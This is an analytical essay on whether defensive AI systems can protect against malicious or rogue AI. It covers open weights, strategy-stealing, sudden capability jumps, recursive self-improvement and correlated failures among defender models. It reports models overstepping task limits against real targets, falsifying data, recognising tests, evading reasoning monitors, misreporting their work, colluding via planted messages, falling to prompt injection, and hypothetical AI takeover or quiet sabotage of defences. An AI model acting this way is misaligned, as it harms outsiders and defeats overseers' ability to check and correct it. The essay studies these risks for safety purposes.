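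Microsoft's published letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about cost, competition and national leadership, but two of its ten paragraphs argue that open weights help people defend against attacks. The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks, but argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models are not safe by default either, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. Relying on a few closed models also creates "single points of failure". With open weights, many teams can look for a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software.

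Having many people inspect AI models can improve the ones that honest people use without making attackers' models any safer. AI differs from other software in this respect. A bug in a web server hurts the person who runs the server, so she wants the repaired version, but a model without safeguards hurts other people, so a criminal who runs it has reason to keep the old copy.

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models over safety concerns. He considers that reasonable after the shutdown of Fable 5 in June. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that other companies use to run open models.

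### The strategy-stealing assumption

Altman, Zuckerberg and the signatories all expect a well-equipped majority to hold its own against a malicious minority. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives a theoretical version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that doesn't pursue what people want) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of influence. This influence must be "flexible", meaning that people can decide later what to do with it.

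The name comes from game theory. In a game like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If she did, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy himself.

Suppose a malicious group with AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and 99 peaceful groups control 1% each. If every peaceful group copies whatever the malicious group does, and does it equally well, all 100 groups should on average end up with equal shares, leaving the peaceful groups with 99% in total.

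This depends on how quickly and how well they copy. If the malicious group finds a way to double its resources every year, its share of the total changes as follows.

| What the 99 peaceful groups do | Malicious share after 3 years | After 7 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at once and equally well | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Copy equally well, but start three years late | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
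| Copy at once, but grow by only 50% a year | 2.3% | 7% | 50% |
| Do not copy, and do not grow | 7.5% | 56% | 99.8% |

Late starters lose ground once, and copying keeps that loss from growing but doesn't reverse it. A lasting handicap is worse in the end. If safety checks or legal duties slow the peaceful groups' growth to 50% a year, the malicious group owns half of everything by year 16, even though it was outnumbered 99 to 1 at the start.

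Christiano gives several reasons why copying may fail. The most basic is that alignment is hard. If people can build powerful AI but cannot make it pursue their goals, peaceful groups have no system they can trust to carry out the strategy. In the discussion below his post, he adds that even if researchers solve the technical problem, plenty of people may not bother to use the solution. Others may hand their resources to an unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time".

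An AI that cares only about the distant future can also gain from patience, because it can invest everything it has while most people spend much of what they have on the present. Christiano thinks this, like the late start in the table, may give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, who objects to several of his points in the discussion, replies that a one-time advantage could still deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

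Wei Dai also doubts that people can copy a strategy they don't understand. A subtle plan may look wrong to the person whose AI suggests it. If the AI defers to her and drops the plan, she falls behind, but if it overrides her, she no longer controls it. Christiano answers that she can give the AI a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence she can later use to get what she wants. Wei Dai suspects that Christiano has narrow instructions in mind when he argues that such an AI is safe, and broad ones when he argues that it can compete.

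Other strategies don't help a defender, even one who can copy them perfectly. If a malicious group threatens to release a deadly virus unless everyone gives in, peaceful groups gain nothing by making the same threat, because they care about the people the virus would kill.

That example suggests that Christiano's assumption isn't enough to support the defensive argument. The assumption concerns shares of influence, but a group that never controls more than 1% of the world's resources may still do terrible damage with them, and the majority could end up with 99% of whatever is left. Copying a rival's strategy works when the rival wants markets, territory or political power, but defending against one who wants to destroy takes a different strategy, such as a vaccine, and the resources to carry it out.

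Wei Dai suggests treating strategy-stealing as a goal to work towards rather than an assumption. If that is too hard, he thinks one group could try to gain an advantage large enough to prevent any unaligned AI from arising, or the world's governments could try to prevent it together. Access limits are a much milder attempt at such prevention.

### Who holds the defending systems

People who say that good AI will stop bad AI may have very different arrangements in mind. In his essay, Zuckerberg calls for three: superintelligence for everyone, early access for the government so that it can repair critical systems, and several leading laboratories whose models can check each other.

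If everyone has access to advanced AI systems, protection comes from having many defenders who know their own software and circumstances. A volunteer who maintains free software can use the systems to check her code without asking a company's permission, and nobody has to guess in advance which defenders will matter. But attackers get the same tools at the same time, so defenders must either have more resources than attackers or be able to defend themselves with few.

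If vetted defenders get the systems before others do, their head start protects people, as long as it lasts until they finish their repairs. Vetted access to Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber works this way. A volunteer may have to wait for access, and everyone depends on the company or government body that grants it to choose the right defenders.

A few public-interest laboratories could also hold the strongest systems and defend everyone else, as in the network Bengio has proposed. Protection would then depend on how good those few systems are and how carefully people run them. An attacker would have to steal such a system or build one. The volunteer would not get a tool herself, but a laboratory would tell her about the flaws it had found in her code. The laboratories would need strong checks because they would hold so much power.

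Evidence for one way of providing access to AI is often used to support another. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to defend itself in July 2026 showed that a freely available system can be useful in an emergency, but not that vetted access to a closed model would have served the company worse. If approved defenders repair thousands of flaws with Mythos 5.2, that is not a reason to publish the model's weights. The July letter's point about comparable capabilities doesn't specifically support open weights either, because a hosted model could also give defenders those capabilities. The case for open weights depends on the defenders whom gatekeepers overlook and the risk that a provider withdraws a model people rely on.

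Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses on which technologies people build rather than who holds them. ChainCatcher dates his idea of defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", to a November 2023 essay. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, defines it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technology, especially the kinds that improve their ability to defend rather than to cause harm. According to ChainCatcher, he believes the darkest moments in history often come when attack has a large advantage over defence, for example when creating a virus is easier than developing a vaccine.

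Its emphasis on decentralisation is the part of d/acc closest to the view that everyone should have defensive systems. Unchained reports that Buterin thinks a decentralised society discourages people from attacking others. But d/acc does not require anyone to publish every powerful model. Buterin's main worry is a superintelligent AI that destroys humanity or permanently takes away its power. Coinlive reports that he would hold users, deployers and developers of AI responsible and set up a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial hardware. Someone who agrees with him could support limits on the most dangerous models as long as people use the time to build defences.

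The startup incubator Entrepreneur First created a programme inspired by Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him. Such companies could help under whichever arrangement a society chooses, because better filters, vaccines or software checks change the offence-defence balance, which is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent the attack.

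### What the argument needs

Whoever holds the systems, the defensive argument depends on five conditions.

- The defenders' systems are safe, because one that pursues harmful goals of its own adds to the threat.
- They are about as capable as the attacker's system, so that they can recognise what it is doing and respond effectively.
- Defence does not cost far more than attack, since even a 99-to-1 majority runs out of resources first if stopping an attack costs more than 99 times as much as launching it.
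- People deploy the defences in time, before an attack does damage that nobody can repair.
- The systems do not all fail together, as they might if they shared a flaw that let an attacker past every one of them on the same day.

Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Defenders with much better systems can manage a defence that takes more resources, and defences that take few resources help people with only mediocre systems. Having many systems does little to make up for a lack of safety or variety, though, because a thousand copies of a flawed system all have the same flaw.

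## What if the malicious system is far more capable than the defenders?

Bengio worries most about the condition of comparable capability, because his main fear is a system far more capable than all the safe ones.

### Bengio's sudden jump

In Bengio's scenario, someone finds an algorithmic improvement, a better way to train or run AI models. Companies already own enormous datasets and data centres, so the finder can apply it at scale without waiting for new equipment. The result is a system much more intelligent than any human, or than any other existing AI. The people controlling it then have "something like dynamite in their hands". If they misuse it, or give it a goal that turns out badly, the world's many safe systems may not recognise what it is doing in time to stop it.

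The hard takeoff that Alexander imagined in 2015 is more extreme. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical version, in which a small team causes the takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was the best-known advocate of this view. In Bengio's version, a company with large data centres could instead make the discovery and use it immediately.

Published estimates give a rough idea of how large a jump in capability would have to be before having more defenders stopped helping. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. On its figures, an algorithm that can train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power is worth about 15 points on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.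 A tenfold gain takes about two years at the usual pace, with efficiency tripling each year, but in Bengio's scenario one developer gets it all at once.

The same paper models how far quantity can replace quality in AI research. One extra index point has the same effect as using 16% to 35% more computing power to run the model, which is like increasing the number of copies by the same percentage. If this trade-off also held for defence, defenders who missed the improvement would need the following amounts of computing power to match the leader.

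| Sudden gain in efficiency | Leader's advantage in index points | Computing power defenders need (low estimate) | Computing power defenders need (high estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 | 3 times the leader's | 9 times the leader's |
| 10 times | 15 | 9 times | 89 times |
| 100 times | 30 | 89 times | 8,000 times |

A majority with 99 times the leader's computing power could therefore cope with a tenfold gain. After a hundredfold gain, it would keep up only on the low estimate. Defenders are probably worse off than this suggests, because the formula assumes that enough copies of a weak model can always do the work of a strong one. A thousand chess beginners who vote on each move still lose to a grandmaster. The estimates of the trade-off are also old and combine two studies of different tasks.

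One objection to the scenario is that better algorithms may be of little use without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which ability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and computing power. Suppose algorithmic quality rises from 10 to 1,000. A small team with 5 units of computing power stays at an ability of 25. A company with 50 units goes from 500 to 2,500, then has to build more data centres to go further. If reality is anything like this, a small team is unlikely to make a sudden jump in ability, but a leading company could still pull well ahead.

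Another objection is that so many well-funded companies are looking for large improvements that they should find them piece by piece, long before anyone could make them in one leap. Profitable technologies usually develop this way, but there are exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, which manufacturers could have added decades earlier.

### Why the pace matters

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin says that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, whoever is slightly ahead gets further ahead. In his worst case, somebody discovers "some magic leap", uses it to find all the other possible improvements first, and takes over everything. He doubts that competitors would stay close in power in such an unpredictable environment.

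For example, suppose two developers each double the capability of their systems every year, and one is six months behind the other. The leader's system is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If both start doubling every three months, the same six-month delay makes the leader's system four times as capable.

The defensive argument is stronger if progress is gradual, because the defenders' systems stay close in capability to the attacker's. People also encounter each dangerous ability in a weak form first, when mistakes do less harm and there is still time to adapt.

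Having time to adapt doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Yudkowsky asks people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he can find the AI that talks users out of AI-induced psychosis. Chatbots had improved gradually, but he sees no sign that anyone built a remedy before the harm appeared.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

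The most discussed route to a sudden lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio points out that an AI only has to match the best human AI researchers to start this process. Its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, possibly all inside one company. He thinks these copies might take AI from human level to far beyond it within months.

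Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process would become a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without more human researchers or more computers. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must be greater than one:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
- how much research effort increases with each extra index point of AI ability;
- how many index points a given improvement in algorithms adds.

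They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so the second must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional index point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

The paper's best evidence was a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% per point. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, and considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the recent rate would be right at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

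Newer evidence points to faster progress. METR, the research organisation where Cunningham works, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess in November 2026 was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Test scores began rising faster around October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation.

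People disagree about how far to trust these figures. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence for the 80% figure shortly before a stock market launch at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks the twofold figure understates how much research has sped up. On this argument, AI helps with research work but doesn't directly supply chips or data, and the easiest ideas go first, so research must have sped up by far more than double to double overall progress. Both points can be right. The redactions make the 80% figure hard to check, but if it is correct, AI already does a great deal of the work.

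METR's finding is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, because AI can speed up research considerably even if the process can't sustain itself. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's view that AI can't yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. METR also found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle to progress in the coming year.

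OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar trend at a rival company. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are the company's own measurements, and it says humans remain central.

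Such unevenness could make an acceleration temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If AI improves only one part of the process, the other parts eventually limit overall progress, and some parts can only improve so far. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may accelerate first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. An attacker who is far ahead of defenders in software alone can still do a lot of damage.

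None of this evidence shows a sudden jump. Two years of progress in one is fast, but it gives competitors months to respond, and several of them seem to be accelerating together. A personal blog post, *2027*, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". If the leading companies all speed up by similar amounts, the gaps between them in months may not grow, but the gap between their systems and everyone else's will. The past record also can't rule out a future discovery.

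### The strongest models may be internal

The test scores that METR examined included scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything available to the public. The July letter's argument that defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers' therefore has a gap. Even if everyone could use every released model, the public would still have less capable models than the company's own staff, because open weights only give access to what a developer chooses to publish.

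The gap between a company's internal models and its public ones matters little against an ordinary criminal, who can't use the internal models either. It does matter if a spy steals an internal model, an employee misuses one, or one goes rogue. Outsiders might then face a system stronger than any they had seen or tested their defences against. The company and its closest rivals would be the defenders most likely to have a comparable system.

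Defenders who have access to a model may also be unable to run it at scale. At OpenAI's list prices, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. A volunteer who maintains free software could have the same model and get only a small fraction of the work out of it.

### When careful developers are ahead

A capability lead helps defenders if they hold it. Partly for this reason, Scott Alexander, who opposed OpenAI's original plan to publish everything, has become neutral about open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Alexander, 2026) puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are aligned and the open ones are dangerous, the closed ones have six months "to warn us, prepare for the danger, and chart a strategy". Alexander expects the offence-defence balance to favour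 people even after that.

He also says he used to worry more because he assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone who had them could become a leading developer. Today a person who downloads a model can use it but lacks the computing power to build a better one.

Alexander's argument depends on the closed models being aligned, and he says nobody currently knows how to align AI. Faster progress could also make it harder for a developer to tell whether its models are aligned. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, warns that advances could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and test safeguards. The leading company might then mistake the dangerous system for the defenders' best one.

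Faster progress also doesn't give defenders more time to prepare. If AI advances twice as fast, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, so the defenders' tools are further ahead. But a hospital that needs eight months to replace its computers still has only six, and the open model that arrives after those six months will be more capable than it would have been at the old pace.

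### When the dangerous system is ahead

In the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, the leading AI deceives the company that built it, gains control of the economy and kills almost everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in this scenario while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then.

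He concludes that defence is unrealistic only if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up. He therefore wants capable AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, although he also favours slowing down superintelligence. The defenders don't have to win outright, because an AI that already has a comfortable position has a reason not to attack if there is a high probability that the attack would even partly fail.

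Buterin sets three preconditions for defenders to hold out against a far more capable AI. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not dominate public information so completely that people no longer want to defend themselves. To help meet the third condition, he proposes giving people AIs that are loyal to them, so that anyone facing a super-persuasive AI has a slightly weaker one helping her analyse its arguments.

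Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open source carries risks, but he thinks even a six-month lead is probably too much. A stronger AI could think of a strategy its rivals had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion and at least one had an aligned AI. He doubts they would, because aligning a system would set a careful company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, replies that a six-month delay seems fine when an attacker needs years to build physical infrastructure.

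Who is right depends on the kind of attack. If the attack requires factories and robots, these take time to build, so a rival six months behind can see them being built and respond. A six-month lead could be decisive in an attack that needs only software or persuasion, because the leader might finish before the rival notices.

Defenders may also depend on the leading AI for their defences, and it could produce weak versions of the tools that would stop it. Kokotajlo expects that such a system could fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that matter, without anyone being sure it had done so on purpose. Davidson suggests asking human experts to draw up their own list of the fifty most promising projects and checking what the AI omitted, but he concedes that a company probably wouldn't go to that much trouble.

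### When nobody is far ahead

Defenders might lose even if the malicious system is no more capable than theirs. In a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes supposes that researchers have learned how to control AI with human-level general ability, but that some people still build it carelessly. He doubts that the controlled systems would reliably stop the others, because destroying things is generally easier than protecting them and responsible owners will make their AI obey the law and wait for human approval. An uncontrolled system can steal computing power, break into networks and act at once.

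One reply is that obeying the law has advantages too. A lawful defender can raise money openly, hire people, warn the public and ask the police or the army for help, while a rogue AI has to hide as long as anyone could shut it down. This is a good answer to a slow build-up of power, but a weaker one to a single quick attack, which might be over before an official had approved a response.

Buterin would rely less on catching attackers, since he prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that hunt down all the wolves. A company can legally repair its software or filter its air, and it doesn't need to know who might attack. Defenders can also do most of this work before an attack, when waiting for human approval does little harm.

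Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since body armour for everyone isn't feasible. He considers superintelligence a similar case. He argues that weaker systems can perhaps be misaligned without disaster, but that the most powerful ones at any given time must be aligned. He wants countries to jointly govern the development of such systems, and believes there is a way to do so that is reasonably likely to work even if attack generally beats defence.

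## Can the defending systems be trusted, and does variety among them help?

Kokotajlo's rule that the most powerful systems must be aligned applies to the defenders' systems too. An AI that searches a hospital's network for flaws has the access and the skill to do the hospital serious harm. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposes fighting rogue AIs with assistants that are also smarter than humans, but warns that the assistants could go rogue too. He wrote that nobody knew how to build an AI system with guaranteed safety. Three years later, developers still offer test results instead of a guarantee, and it takes a great many good results to show that a system is safe.

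### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer puts a model through 20,000 independent tests and sees no harmful act. By the statistical "rule of three", the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%, at 95% confidence. If people then give the model a million tasks a day, as many as 150 of them could go wrong. The developer would need three million clean tests to bring that limit down to one failure a day.

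The amount of evidence needed to call a system "demonstrably safe" depends on the worst thing the system could do. A company could tolerate 150 failures a day in software that drafts letters, but even one failure may be too many in a system that can shut down a power grid.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real tasks and that the model behaves the same way in both. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and in 51% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded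 that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Defenders' models that overstepped

The most worrying results of 2026 involve models of the kind that companies give to vetted defenders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given them access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

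The tests were partly to blame. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

AISI published a second set of results on 28 September, this time from simulations that touched no real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs with its cyber classifiers off. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

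Clear instructions helped. In results AISI supplied for Astra's launch, the model went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it. But defenders can't foresee everything they should forbid, and they can't rely on the model to check with them. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, even when it had recognized in its reasoning that the reply was automated.

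### Mitigation that worked

OpenAI's tests show that training can reduce this kind of behaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company added a shortcut outside the assigned target to some of the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did. In simulated office work, 18.8% of Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's had a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data. Instructing Sol to ask the user before taking certain steps cut its rate to 8.0% without retraining.

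OpenAI's test with the shortcut makes Astra look much safer than Sol, but AISI's simulations make it look more dangerous, although both used hard hacking challenges. Skill may explain part of the difference. AISI's percentages count completed attacks, and Astra, the better hacker, may complete attacks that Sol would start but not finish. Astra may also have learned to avoid misbehaving in some situations but not others. OpenAI warns that a clean result on two planted services is weak evidence about other situations. Anyone who chose a defender by its score on a single test could easily choose the wrong one.

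Later versions are not always safer. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. The decision is good evidence that a developer's own tests can lead it to stop a release, at least when the company is under heavy public scrutiny.

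OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. By then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.1's failures had included dishonest reporting, so OpenAI had not fully solved the problem. thezvi thinks similar scores mean that alignment has worsened, since newer models are better at recognising tests.

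Developers also monitor their models in use, partly by reading the reasoning the models write down as they work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this has become less reliable. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, and it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. Open-weight defensive systems, which would be the most widely available, are also the least supervised because they have no monitor unless their owners set one up.

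An attacker may also try to turn a system against the defender using it. A system that screens email or incoming code has to read whatever attackers send, and they can hide instructions in it. On a set of 1,810 such attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. This is a large improvement, but criminals can try more than 15 times.

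None of this suggests that today's models are plotting against their owners. AISI explains the agents' behavior in the July runs as an attempt to complete their assigned task. An earlier study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of any of four frontier models sabotaging safety research. Such systems seem safe enough to look for flaws under narrow permissions while people review what they propose. But the evidence doesn't support letting them act alone where a single mistake could be irreparable.

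### When one flaw defeats every defender

If nobody can prove that a particular system is safe, defenders might use several and have each check the others for mistakes. This works only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes, which copies of one model rarely do. Giving the copies to different operators protects against a careless or corrupt operator but does not fix the model's own flaws. To reduce those shared flaws, defenders need models from different developers, with different training data and designs.

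Security experts made a similar argument about ordinary software long before today's AI. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and six co-authors compared the dominance of Microsoft's Windows to a farming monoculture, in which one disease can destroy the whole crop. Most personal computers ran Windows, so a program that exploited one flaw in it could spread to most of them. The trade association that published the paper included competitors of Microsoft, but the argument doesn't depend on who published it.

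A shared flaw can greatly reduce the benefit of using several detectors. Suppose five detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and one alarm is enough to stop an attack. If their misses are independent, all five miss about 0.03% of attacks (0.2⁵). Now suppose that half of each detector's misses come from a single flaw that all five share. That flaw lets 10% of attacks past every detector. The other misses rarely coincide, so the total stays at about 10%, roughly 300 times the rate with independent misses.

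| Number of detectors | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses come from a shared flaw | All miss, if half of misses come from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the second detector provides nearly all the benefit that extra detectors can offer. After that, defenders gain more by finding the shared flaw than by adding a third system that also has it.

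The real risk could be worse than the table shows, because its figures are for attacks that arrive at random. An attacker who discovers the shared flaw will use it every time, so every attack will get through. If the detectors were truly independent, he would have to find one attack that happens to beat all five.

More detectors also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, five independent detectors together flag almost 5%, and a small hospital may not have the staff to look into them all. The hospital could respond only when at least three of the five agree, but the group would then miss 5.8% of attacks instead of 0.03%, even if the detectors shared no flaws.

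### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies are much less independent than they seem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random picks. Having the same developer raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if different companies had built them.

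Later studies found similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies had more similar failures than two weak models from the same company. This is a problem for the defensive argument, because defenders need capable systems, whose failures are the most alike.

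*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some likely reasons why different AI systems can share flaws. Developers train on much of the same public text, build on common base models, and measure progress with the same tests. A flaw in any of these can end up in products that look unrelated.

Variety still helps. The same paper cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which AI agents wrote three versions of a program and a majority vote decided each output. Average failures fell from about 387 to 131. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the differences among 38 models by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their texts. They then scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, after allowing for chance. The score was 0.167 for the most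 similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. These twofold to threefold gains are well worth having but far smaller than the 300-fold difference in the calculation above.

How defenders combine the models also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A court can't benefit from this because it doesn't know which model is right, but a security team sometimes can, because it can investigate an alarm that only one system raises.

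Most of these figures come from exam questions and forecasts. Models might overlook the same attacks more often or less often than they choose the same wrong answer, so defenders would have to measure this on attacks before relying on a particular mix of models.

Systems that start out independent can also influence each other. In AISI's July runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI tested for this by giving agents a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. If defenders can pass messages to each other, one compromised system may be able to recruit the others.

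### The price of variety

Every additional system is also one more that might be unsafe. Suppose each design has a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it dangerous. If all ten systems are copies of one design, there is a 2% chance that all ten are dangerous. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to 18%, but the other nine will usually be safe.

Whether variety is safer than ten copies of one system depends on what a single bad system can do. If nine sound systems can contain it, variety is safer, because when the copies are bad, no sound system is left to contain them. If one system can cause irreparable harm before the others react, variety makes a disaster about nine times as likely. People who expect slow, visible attacks should therefore want more variety than people who fear a single fast one.

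Ten designs also need ten sets of tests. Outside testers seem to get little time even with one important model. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra. If the same testers divided their time among ten designs, each would get a weaker check, and its chance of a hidden flaw might exceed 2%.

Bengio's proposed network of public-interest laboratories is a compromise between one system and very many. Several independent groups would each pursue their own approach to defensive AI and share their progress. If one of them produced a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs of at least equal ability. Sharing keeps the laboratories at similar levels of capability, but if they all adopt a flawed training method, their systems could fail in the same way. Bengio would also keep defensive methods secret so that attackers can't design around them, which means fewer outsiders could find the flaws.

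### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio has since proposed a different kind of defender. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and other researchers describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories that fit the data and estimate the probability of each. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer is. The system would be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals of its own.

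Such a system could guard an ordinary AI agent. For example, before the agent changed a hospital's network, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the change would do serious harm, and a simple rule would block the change if the estimate were too high. The agents in AISI's tests overstepped because they were trying to finish a task. A system without a task lacks that reason to overstep or to hide what it has done.

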